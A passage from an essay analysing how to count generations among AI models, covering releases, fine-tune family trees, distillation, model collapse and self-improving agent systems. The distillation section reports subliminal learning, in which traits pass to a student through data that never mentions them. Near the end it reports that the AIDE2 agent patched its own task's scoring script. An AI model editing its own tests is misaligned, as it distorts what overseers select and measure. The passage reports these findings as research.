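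A model may have a different parent under each of these routes. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's announcement described it as near GPT-6 Astra in intelligence at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices (companies bill by the token, a fragment of text). GPT-6.1 Sol might descend from GPT-6 Sol by further training, from Astra by distillation, or from both. A week is little time to train, test and launch a successor, so OpenAI probably developed the two Sol models in parallel. In that case they would be siblings, and the week between their releases would not be a generation time.

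A model's parent can also belong to another company. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to collect its outputs, train a model on them and release it. His objection concerns generation time, because it implies a minimum age at which a model can have offspring by distillation. It would be weaker against a company distilling its own models, because the company can start months before launch.

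It is easy to believe that something passes from one release to the next, but harder to show that behavior is inherited. Lo and Zhao assume inheritance without measuring it.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that, over several releases, Gemini models improved greatly at algebra problems stated in words, more slowly at the same problems drawn as pictures, and little at spotting what was missing from an image. A weakness that persists like this looks like an inherited trait. However, they found a similar unevenness in OpenAI's models, which do not descend from Gemini in any known way. Companies that train similar designs on similar internet text may end up with the same weakness independently.

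Biologists have the same difficulty with children who resemble their parents because they grew up in the same house, so they compare adopted children with both their biological and adoptive families. A similar test here would be whether a new Gemini model resembles the previous Gemini model more than it resembles a rival's model of the same date. A laboratory could go further and train descendants of two different models on identical data. If the descendants still differed in the way their parents did, that would be good evidence that weights or distilled outputs carry the trait.

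Models of the same brand can also differ in their traits. In early tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues on a standard human intelligence scale, Claude 3 Opus scored below the first percentile on visual puzzles and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the tenth. The two models belong to different tiers, so this isn't a clean comparison of parent and offspring, but the gap is a reason not to take a shared name as evidence of shared traits.

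### Versions that live side by side

AI model releases overlap, unlike generations in the simplest evolutionary models, where each generation dies as the next is born. OpenAI kept GPT-4 available to developers until October 23, 2026, after twelve later releases in the table above had come out, including GPT-6 Astra. In early December 2026, Anthropic's customers could choose among six versions of Opus, from 4.5 to 5.5.

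Old and new models may even work within the same product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards would pass queries on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8. A user of Fable 5 may therefore get an answer from either model.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a general model and three months' notice for a specialized one, but it may retire previews with two weeks' notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI has been retiring its models sooner after release. GPT-4 lasted 43 months and GPT-4o will have lasted 32 when it shuts down in January 2027, but GPT-5 will have lasted only 16 when it shuts down on December 11, 2026. Anthropic's Opus 3 lasted 22 months, and Opus 4.5 will have lasted 14.

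A model's age alone does not determine when it is retired. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex to shut down on April 1, 2027, but had set no date for GPT-5.2, which was released between them. The date can also depend on which company runs the model. According to T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, the German computing company planned to drop Opus 5 and Fable 5 from its service on November 30, 2026. Anthropic, however, will keep both running on its own service until at least the summer of 2027.

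Retiring a model need not be as final as a death. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones and, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, because keeping them public is costly and complex. But the company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday. It could in principle train a new model from the weights of a retired one, much as a seed bank can grow a plant that has disappeared from the wild. Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model cannot do this, because OpenAI shuts down their versions together with the base model.

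Retirement notices usually recommend a replacement, but these recommendations don't form a family tree. Customers want a model that will do the same job at a similar price, and it need not be a descendant of the old one. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small model, to users of both GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o, its flagship of 2024. It recommends GPT-6.1 Sol to users of GPT-5, but the earlier GPT-6 Sol to users of the later GPT-5.1.

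The recommended replacements also change over time. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an earlier schedule that listed GPT-5.5 as GPT-5's replacement. Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 3 in June 2025, and the company's retirement notice now recommends Opus 4.8, which came out eleven months after the announcement. A model's parent can't change once the model is made, so a list of replacements that companies revise can't be a record of descent.

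Some releases leave no successor. OpenAI launched the video model Sora 2 in September 2025 and shut it down a year later, and endoflife.date lists no replacement. Some parent models may also never have been released. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI gave up on launching GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems and launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on GPT-6.1 Astra, the parent of its current flagship is missing from every list of releases.

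### Computing the parent-offspring gap

Computing a generation time for releases takes a date and a parent for every model. Write t(i) for the release date of model i, and let w(i, j) be the share of its inheritance that comes from an earlier model j, with the shares for each model adding up to 1. The generation time is then

T = (1/n) · Σ w(i, j) · [t(i) − t(j)],

where the sum runs over all parent-offspring pairs and n is the number of offspring. If a model has one parent, its share is 1 and the model simply contributes the gap between two dates. A model that draws equally on parents 50 and 250 days old contributes 150 days.

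OpenAI's nine releases since GPT-5 show how much the answer depends on parentage. If each descends from the release just before it, the gaps are the intervals in the table, and T is 52 days.

Suppose GPT-5 was the base model for versions 5.1 to 5.6 and for GPT-6, and GPT-6 was the base model for 6.1 and 6.2. The gaps from GPT-5 are 97, 126, 182, 210, 259, 336 and 392 days, and those from GPT-6 are 26 and 75 days. The nine gaps average 189 days. If each model instead took half its inheritance from the previous release and half from its base model, T would be 121 days.

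The base-model case also requires choosing whether to count versions 5.1 to 5.6, which would have no offspring and so would not be ancestors of GPT-6.2. The method of Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre would skip them because it traces a line of descent backward from the present. From GPT-6.2, that line runs back 75 days to GPT-6 and another 392 days to GPT-5, an average of 234 days per generation.

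| Assumed parents of OpenAI's releases since GPT-5 | Generation time |
|---|---|
| The previous release | 52 days |
| Half the previous release, half the base model | 121 days |
| The base model, averaged over all nine releases | 189 days |
| The base model, averaged along the line that leads to GPT-6.2 | 234 days |

Every row uses the same dates, yet the longest generation time is four and a half times the shortest. OpenAI does not publish which weights a release started from, so an outsider can narrow this range only by guessing. Running a calculation with both the shortest and longest times is safer than choosing 52 days just because that figure is easy to compute.

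Recent releases also bias the average downward. GPT-6 was 75 days old when GPT-6.2 came out, so the average does not yet include any offspring it may have at 200 or 300 days. Dropping its two existing offspring from the base-model average raises T from 189 days to 229. The bias is worst for young families such as Fable, whose oldest member was five months old in November 2026.

### The four questions

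At first sight, a model's traits do seem to affect its success after release. Customers compare models and can switch between them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites a coding test in which Opus 5 completed 70 percent of tasks at $8.23 each and Fable 5 completed 70.5 percent at $17.32, which would lead many programmers to choose the cheaper model. Developers also select among models. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior before any customer had used it. Releases are also public and dated, and they mark when a set of weights reaches customers.

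However, customers choose how many copies of a model will run, while developers choose which models to build on. If every Anthropic customer moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5, Opus 5 would have far more instances, but Anthropic could still base its next model on Fable 5. Customers' choices count as selection on releases only if popularity influences what the developer builds next. It probably does, but indirectly, through revenue and user data. Lo and Zhao leave this link out of their model, and they list selection through the organizations that build and deploy AI among the things it does not capture.

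The question about an identifiable parent is the hardest to answer well. An outsider can name the previous version in the same tier, but the new model's weights, training data and the outputs used for distillation may come from elsewhere, including from unreleased models. A company modeling its own lineage knows much more and could often answer this question when a regulator or an academic could not. The question about differing traits is easier, because successive releases plainly differ. It remains uncertain how much of a new model's behavior comes from its predecessor and how much from fresh data that its rivals also use.

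Only some releases become parents of later models. If the base-model account of OpenAI's releases is right, six of the eight models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra left no offspring. Many animals leave none either, so this alone is not an objection to the evolutionary comparison, but it does mean that the number of releases overstates the number of generations.

The most serious weakness is the small number of individuals. As a rough rule in population genetics, selection overcomes chance only when the selection advantage per generation is larger than one divided by the number of individuals. With ten competing model families, the advantage would have to exceed about 10 percent per generation. The type in the earlier 100-generation example, which left 9.6 percent more offspring, would fall just short, so its success would depend largely on chance events at companies, such as lawsuits, funding rounds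 and the departure of a few engineers.

The number of generations so far is also small. Lo and Zhao simulated how AI populations would change once humans stopped restricting which systems could be deployed. In the three cases they tried, the typical time to come close to the mix that selection favors ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. OpenAI's main line has had 13 generations since GPT-4, even counting every release in the table.

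## Counting fine-tuning, distillation and merging runs as generations

OpenAI's main line of models is short, and outsiders mostly have to guess which model descends from which. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have far more descendants and better records. Most of them are on Hugging Face, a website where companies and hobbyists share models. Gilestro writes that the site passed three million models by 2026 and that most are fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few originals.

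A fine-tuned model's parent is the model whose weights the run loaded, and whoever started the run knows which model that was. Many developers leave the parent's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used with them. Others quantize the parent, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, so the merged model has more than one parent. A distilled model can have two parents of different kinds, because the teacher supplies the training examples and another model may supply the student's starting weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these methods as links between a parent and a child.

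*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) defines a generation as fine-tuning a model once on a new dataset. Each run makes many small adjustments to the weights, which are not generations themselves. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these adjustments as development, like the growth of an embryo, because it is finished models that people copy, modify and abandon.

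### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on the site. In one tree, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have offspring of their own.

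The count for the whole site includes 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tune in this count has one parent, so chains of the same length all end in different models. Subtracting each total from the one before it therefore gives the number of models that are exactly one or two fine-tunes from their earliest recorded ancestor.

| Generations from the earliest recorded ancestor | Fine-tuned models | Share |
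|---|---|---|
| One | 150,150 | 78.6% |
| Two | 29,957 | 15.7% |
| Three or more | 10,965 | 5.7% |

A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep if adapters, quantized copies and merges also count as generations, but the typical fine-tune is one generation from its base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that only 7 percent of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

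The trees are wide because popular parents have very many offspring. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of siblings, or roughly 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune. A thousand fine-tunes of one parent are a single generation, however many people made them. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, the number of models based on Alibaba's Qwen family grew by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year. One new model about every seven minutes is a birth rate, not a generation time, just as the fraction of a second between human births worldwide is not the length of a human generation.

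*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 2.56 million models recorded up to February 2026. Its network of related models has 685,139 members, including 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges. Only 29,286 members have both a parent and offspring, so about one derived model in 21 has become a parent, although some of the newest may still do so.

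These figures depend on what uploaders write down. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had not stated the method used to produce more than half of them. They trained a program to infer the missing entries from the files that describe each model's structure, and the number of chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Some of the inferences may be wrong, but most of the chains clearly could not be traced from the original records. The size of the Qwen family is also uncertain. Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

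A model's parent is hard to identify when it isn't documented. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested an earlier rule that picks the model with the smallest weights overall as the ancestor. The rule picked the right base model in only three of 16 families. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no generation is missing between the models it examines. Uploads often break that assumption, because a developer may fine-tune a model five times in private and upload only the last version. The recorded number of generations is therefore a minimum.

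### How much offspring resemble their parents

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the text that Hugging Face stores about each model, such as its license, languages and tasks. Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. If each offspring independently kept 90 percent of its parent's labels, two siblings would share about 81 percent with each other.

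Researchers have concluded that the changes from parent to offspring are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. For example, a large company's base model may list many languages and come with long documentation, while its fine-tunes list only English and carry a short, automatically generated description. The offspring then look alike because their makers used the same tools for similar purposes, which is little evidence of what the models do. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) also compared the descriptions of parents and offspring and found a median similarity of only 0.13 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is identical.

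Comparing the models themselves is more informative. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* scores how consistent a model's knowledge is with that of a suspected ancestor. The score fell with every round of fine-tuning but still showed the relationship after several rounds. The number of rounds affected the score more than whether the new data came from the same field.

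*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) tracks one trait, the ability to handle images as well as text. Of 1,526 fine-tunes whose parent had the trait, 1,005 (65.9 percent) had it too, compared with 50 of 22,928 (0.2 percent) whose parent only generated text. The trait is identified from task labels, so some of the apparent losses may be labeling differences, but a 300-fold gap is strong evidence of inheritance. The gap is also expected, since fine-tuning rarely adds the components a text model needs to process images.

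### Retraining on a parent's output

Gilestro's formula for the diversity that a lineage loses in each round of retraining has a short derivation. Let H be the probability that two items drawn at random from what a model knows are different. The offspring learns from n samples of its parent's output. Now draw two items at random from what the offspring has learned. With probability 1/n, both draws land on the same sample, so the items are identical. Otherwise they land on two separate samples from the parent, which differ with probability H. The offspring's diversity is therefore H · (1 − 1/n) on average, and after t generations

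H(t) = H(0) · (1 − 1/n)^t.

Rare items can vanish even when no one prefers other items, because a finite sample sometimes misses them. AI researchers call the result model collapse, the deterioration of models that train on earlier models' output. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) connected it to genetics before Gilestro did, for image generators. The paper treats diversity as a continuous quantity, like height, because an image generator can still produce combinations that its training sample did not contain.

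Real data counteract the loss, much as immigrants restore variety to an isolated village. If each generation also trains on m verified real examples, diversity settles at a stable level. When m is much smaller than n, that level is about 2m/(2m + 1) of the diversity in the real data, so it depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the training set. One real example per generation preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95 percent, whether the offspring also learns from two hundred samples or two million.

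A particular rare skill needs many more examples than this. If it appears in one real example in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63 percent chance of containing it. Suppose a laboratory collects 120,000 new verified examples a year and uses each once. Monthly retraining would use 10,000 per round and weekly retraining only about 2,300, so the chance that a round includes the skill would fall from 63 to 21 percent. Reusing old examples would remove most of this difference. Without reuse, a laboratory that shortens its generations must collect real data faster to protect the same skills.

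Trained networks follow the formula only roughly. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits in three thicknesses, thirty kinds of image in all, and then trained each new generator only on its predecessor's images. After fifteen generations, the generator produced only one kind. Adding about 10 percent real digits to each round preserved all thirty. The image generator collapsed faster than the formula predicts because it exaggerated whatever was most common, while the networks that generated sequences collapsed more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. Gilestro could match both results by adding one adjustable setting to the copying step, but its value has to be measured for each network.

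### Merging as sexual reproduction

A lineage that only fine-tunes has to acquire every improvement itself, one after another. Merging lets two lineages acquire different skills at the same time and combine them in one generation, which is the usual explanation of why sexual reproduction can speed up adaptation. Gilestro fine-tuned small language models on three kinds of puzzle and merged them. Over five repetitions, the merged models answered 65 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 59 percent for the best specialist.

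Plain averaging reduces a change found in only one of three parents to a third of its strength. On harder tasks, the average scored 41 percent, no better than the best specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 50 percent. Sending questions to specialists leaves every parent unchanged and creates no new model, so it does not add a generation.

Gilestro's main experiment with language models ran for six generations. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and each learned six skills, one per generation, in a different order. Offspring started with the parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of the new skill, plus 150 examples of old skills if there were any. Gilestro then varied the merging rule and repeated everything with three random starting points.

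| Merging rule | Average accuracy on all six skills at the end |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 79.6% |
| Merge only when it beats the unmerged model | 79.2% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor, three generations back | 66% |
| Always merge with another lineage | 27% |

Lineages that always merged with each other did as well as the rest for three generations and then collapsed. Some skills required incompatible habits, such as answering "yes" or "no" in one and "1" or "2" in another, and an averaged model can't follow both. Gilestro expected the collapse when these skills arrived, but introducing them four generations later did not delay it. The timing depends on something else that builds up with each generation, perhaps the adapter's accumulated training or the number of skills it holds. He could not separate these two because they rise together.

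Merging with an ancestor also complicates counting generations. By the formula used for releases, a model that takes half its weights from its parent and half from an ancestor three generations back is two generations from its parents on average. The 27 percent result applies to a population with inheritance but no selection, since every lineage survives regardless of its score. In a variant, Gilestro replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. This raised the average score early but left the final scores almost unchanged, at 80.4 percent without merging and 79.3 percent with optional merging.

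### What distillation passes on

A student model acquires the abilities its teacher demonstrates, but it can also acquire traits that do not appear in its training examples. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025 and named the effect subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, for instance, and then asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers shows the same preference when asked about animals.

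The student might favor cats because the numbers overtly refer to them, or because it would have favored them anyway. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a replication designed to rule out both explanations. It uses models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with teachers that prefer particular animals, actors or politicians. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait, and a second student trains on output from the same model without the instruction. Only a difference between the two students counts as inheritance from the teacher.

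Subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites more recent work in which traits also passed between different models, provided the questions covered a broad range of subjects. A developer that distills its own model into a smaller relative may therefore pass on traits that no one would find by reading the training examples. This is less likely, though still possible, when a rival trains an unrelated model on the outputs, and the chance is not negligible.

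The instructed teacher is also a clear case of an acquired trait becoming inherited. Its preference came from a sentence in its instructions, which left its own weights unchanged, but the student's weights did change. An animal cannot pass on a learned habit through its genes, whereas a change outside an AI model's weights can enter the weights of the next generation. A count of fine-tuning runs alone would not show where that change came from.

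### How long a generation takes

The length of a run depends on the amount of data, the size of the model and the hardware. Gilestro reports the number of examples and the hardware used in his six-generation experiment, but not how long the runs took. Each offspring after the first went through 450 examples three times, or 1,350 in all. At an assumed speed of one example per second, that would take about 23 minutes. One pass through a million examples at the same speed would take almost twelve days.

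However, the length of a run is closer to the length of a pregnancy than to a generation time. If a 23-minute run starts from a model that came out six months ago, parent and offspring are six months apart. Run length equals generation time only if each offspring goes straight into the next run, as in Gilestro's experiment.

None of the studies of Hugging Face reports a typical gap between parent and offspring, although the site records when each model appeared. The deepest chains give a rough limit. Hugging Face's dates begin in March 2022 and Laufer and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about 40 months later, so a chain of nearly 40 generations that started within that period took at most about a month per generation. Only a fast chain could have become so deep in that time.

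Most parents are probably much older. Wei and colleagues counted how many models were built on a given model in the 90 days after its release, and how many were still built on its parent. Their index runs from −1 (all built on the parent) to 1 (all built on the newer model), and it averaged −0.53. Developers who keep returning to the same parent raise the average age at which it has offspring. If a base model gains fine-tunes at a steady rate for a year, its average age when they are created is six months.

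| What the interval measures | Interval |
|---|---|
| Time between new Qwen derivatives in 2026 | 7 minutes |
| A small fine-tuning run at one example per second | 23 minutes |
| One generation in the deepest chains on Hugging Face | About a month at most |
| Average age of a parent with steady offspring for a year | 6 months |

The last figure is more than 11,000 times the second, although both describe fine-tuning. If a developer retrains automatically on each previous result, an evolutionary model should use the length of the whole cycle, including tests, as the generation time. For the families on Hugging Face, which mostly have one generation, months are a better guess than minutes.

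### Selection and the way back to the frontier

Fine-tunes have clearer parents than commercial releases and plainly inherit traits, including some new ones. There is weaker evidence that a model's traits determine how many offspring it has. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) finds that 52 of 4,121 base models account for 80 percent of fine-tunes. Quality could explain this concentration, but so could a famous company name or an early launch. In Cebrian's data, one document-reading model, Donut, is the parent in 28 percent of the links between image-capable models, and the top three parents account for 49 percent. He compares this to a founder effect, in which most of an island's later population descends from the first few arrivals, regardless of their merits.

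By Laufer and colleagues' sibling count, two fine-tunes picked at random have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, the same as if 152 parents each had an equal number of offspring. Under the rough rule used for releases, an advantage would need to be about 0.7 percent per generation for selection to overcome chance, compared with 10 percent among ten competing commercial families. Selection therefore has better odds among open models, but because parentage is so concentrated, the odds are much worse than a population of two million would suggest.

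Requiring offspring to become parents excludes most candidates. Laufer and colleagues left adapters and quantized copies out of their comparison of relatives because these are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring. Quantized copies also add almost no new traits. Counting them would raise the number of offspring without lengthening any line of descent.

None of these studies measures how often a fine-tuned descendant contributes to the next frontier model. Wei and colleagues point out that Hugging Face does not link even Qwen2 to Qwen3, although the two clearly belong to one family. A new base model usually has no recorded parent, so the data cannot show whether Alibaba used anything from the thousands of Qwen fine-tunes other people made. If it did not, those fine-tunes resemble body cells, whose lineages mostly end when the body dies.

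Outside fine-tunes could also influence a developer's later models through training data. Gilestro notes that in documented cases, models generated more than 98 percent of the data for the alignment stage, which shapes a model's behavior after pretraining. But a developer is likely to use its own strongest model to generate that data rather than a stranger's fine-tune. Its staff may also copy a method that worked in an outside fine-tune without using the weights.

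Inside a company, by contrast, a fine-tuned model may well become the parent of the next release. If OpenAI made GPT-5.1 by training GPT-5 further, counting releases and counting fine-tuning runs both give one generation for that step. The counts differ when the company does several runs in sequence and releases only the last model. A forecast for the frontier should count those private runs, but the millions of public fine-tunes with no descendants at the frontier do not shorten the frontier's generation time.

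## Counting agent memory and code updates as generations

An agent can also change without training, through its memory or its harness, the code that controls the model's input and the tools it can use. When the agent rewrites either, the next session starts from the new version. Such a rewrite can take seconds, so these updates look like the best candidates for very short generations.

### One memory system, step by step

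Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it has two kinds of memory. People write instruction files named CLAUDE.md, and the model writes notes of its own, which Anthropic calls auto memory. Suppose a programmer tells Claude that a project's tests only work when a database is running:

1. The session starts without any recollection of earlier ones. Claude Code loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines (or 25 kilobytes) of the notes into the model's context, the text it can see while it works.
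2. After the correction, the model judges whether the information would be useful in a future session. If so, it saves a note. Some sessions save nothing.
3. The session ends and its context disappears, but the note stays on the programmer's disk.
4. The next session on the same project reads the note and starts the database without a reminder.

*Claude Code Memory*, a blog post, adds that the 200 lines come from an index file and that the model opens longer notes on particular topics only when it needs them. The notes stay on one machine.

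No step happens at a fixed interval. If a programmer opens five sessions a day and one leads to a note, the memory changes once a day. An automated agent that saves a note after every task could change its memory every few minutes.

### Learning and reproduction

The database note is an example of learning rather than reproduction, because there is still only one agent after it is written. The takeover formula compares how fast two types multiply, so it does not apply to an agent updating its notes, however often it does so.

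An agent can also learn by changing its code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while solving a software problem, so the change happens within one agent's lifetime.

A project's CLAUDE.md file contains instructions for agents. Programmers usually keep it in source control, the system a team uses to share code, so every teammate who downloads the project gets a copy for their own agent. Teammates can edit their copies separately until they merge them. Each copy has a parent, can differ from it and can be copied in turn.

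Instructions can even pass between products of different companies. When a programmer runs Claude Code's setup command, Claude Code reads instruction files written for rival coding agents and carries the relevant parts into its own instruction file. This requires no training, whereas passing a trait from one company's model weights to another's requires at least distillation.

Anthropic lets programmers link a single set of rules into several projects, and an edit then reaches all of them at once. The projects share one file instead of each having a copy, so the rules cannot diverge between them. Linking the file to another project therefore produces no offspring.

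### Skills that pass between agents

Many agents also store skills, which are written instructions or pieces of code for a particular kind of task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that people still write most of them by hand. Systems can also extract skills from records of past work, discover them by trial and error, or assemble them from simpler ones. The agent Voyager, for example, built up a library of programs while it explored the game Minecraft.

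Skills can spread in several ways:

- *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes SkillClaw, which pools the records of many users' agents into one shared repository. A lesson from one user's agent can then help a stranger's.
- In *EvoSkill-S1* (2026), a specially trained model proposes new versions of stored skills, and an evaluator guides which of them enter the bank. The model that uses the skills doesn't change.
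- *Skill-Pro* (2026) draws a family tree of skills, each with a lifespan that ends when the system prunes it for poor results.
- *AgentPSO* (2026) starts a group of agents with different written instructions. The agents solve the same problems, compare results, and revise their instructions using the best versions that they and the group have found.

In the first three, the skill is the unit that has descendants. An agent may hold fifty skills, some revised yesterday and some unchanged for a year, so it has no single generation time. Bacteria are similar because they carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that can pass between cells separately from the main chromosome. A researcher could measure a skill's generation time, T, as the average age of a version when its successor replaces it.

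AgentPSO is closer to learning from colleagues than to inheritance. It is based on particle swarm optimization, in which a fixed group of searchers moves toward the best solutions found so far. No agents are added or removed, so its iterations are rounds of learning rather than generations.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems do run explicit generations of agents. The Gödel machine is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Each round has four steps:

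1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of every working agent so far.
2. **Modify.** A separate model studies a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent, which is itself a coding agent, makes the change in a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
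4. **Keep.** Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

The main run started with one simple agent and produced 80 more, of which 41 (51.3 percent) could still edit code. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the gain came from changes to the code around it.

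A run took about two weeks and produced a new agent every 4.2 hours on average. Because the system worked on two agents at a time, each took about 8.4 hours to make and test. Neither figure is the generation time, because a parent could be in the archive for days before producing a given offspring.

A later experiment can be used to estimate the generation time. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of the system for 60 iterations and counted nine ancestors behind its best agent. Every agent in that version has one parent, so each ancestor is one generation, or about one every seven iterations. At the same ratio, the two-week run would contain 12 generations of about 28 hours each, with an average gain of 2.5 percentage points per generation. The estimate is rough because Weng and colleagues used newer models and the ratio may differ between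 runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the loop matter. The best score was 39.0 percent when the original agent made every modification, so that improved agents did not write their own successors. It was 23.0 percent when the system always modified the latest working agent, so old agents were evidently useful as parents. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

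The 11-point gap between 50.0 and 39.0 percent is probably not due to chance, but the evidence for this is limited. Zhang and colleagues report variation between runs only for Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, where the standard deviation over three runs was 2.3 points.

### Offspring with two parents

Weng and colleagues wanted separate lines of agents to learn from each other. In each iteration, their system picks two agents and pools their records, including past code changes and failed attempts. Each agent then uses the pool to write one offspring. After 30 iterations, the system had produced 60 agents, as many as the one-parent version. Its best agent solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7 percent for the best agent from the one-parent version.

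Weng and colleagues explain the difference by tracing nine useful tools. The best agent in the two-parent system had eight of them, and the best agent in the one-parent system had five. The other four appeared in the one-parent system, but in branches that never passed them on. Merging gives fine-tuned models the same advantage, but the two-parent system gets it without averaging weights.

Both systems switched to a stronger Claude model for the last third of the run. The comparison between them is still fair, but the rise from 20.0 to 71.0 percent probably reflects the stronger model as well as the code updates.

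When agents have two parents, the number of ancestors no longer determines the number of generations. The best agent had 17 ancestors, which could span four generations (2, 4, 8 and 3) or many more. Weng and colleagues write that reaching 71.0 percent took eight iterations, presumably counting only those that changed the best agent's own lineage.

### AIDE2

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE2, a system that improves an agent for AI research. The agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model, within a fixed dollar budget. It can see one score while it works, but it is graded on data it never sees.

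AIDE2 keeps only one parent at a time. An outer agent rewrites the current best agent's code, the system grades the result on a set of research tasks, and the rewrite becomes the new parent only if it scores higher. The outer agent, a product that engineers had developed over two years, did not change during the main run. Parents therefore pass on their code but do not write their offspring, so the outer agent is more like a breeder than a parent.

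In its main run, which lasted eight days, AIDE2 proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Steps averaged about 1.9 hours, so the seven generations averaged 24 hours, ranging from about 4 to 43 hours. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. If they also lasted eight days, their generations would average four days and two days.

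| System | Event counted | Number | Average interval | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | New agent | 80 | 4.2 hours | 0.4 points |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Step in the best agent's line | About 12 (estimate) | 28 hours | 2.5 points |
| AIDE2 | Proposed rewrite | 99 | 1.9 hours | 0.0008 |
| AIDE2 | Accepted rewrite | 7 | 24 hours | 0.011 |

The gains use different scales and cannot be compared between systems. They also measure performance rather than reproduction, so they are not selection advantages.

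Srikanth and colleagues checked the gains on four benchmarks they had not used for selection, and the final agent beat the original on all of them. But most of the improvement came early. The fifth accepted agent did slightly better than the seventh on two of the four benchmarks and almost as well on another. The last two generations added much only on a set of programming-contest problems.

Part of the rise in the grade may also come from a repair to the test. One task's scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch for this. The repair was harmless and arguably helpful, but an agent that can edit its own test can also change what the system selects for.

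Srikanth and colleagues also asked whether an improved agent is better at producing the next one, which would shorten later generations. They put the fifth accepted agent in the outer role and compared it with the human-built agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to settle the question. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure that writes their successors, so generation time could become an inherited trait.

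### Why a generation takes a day

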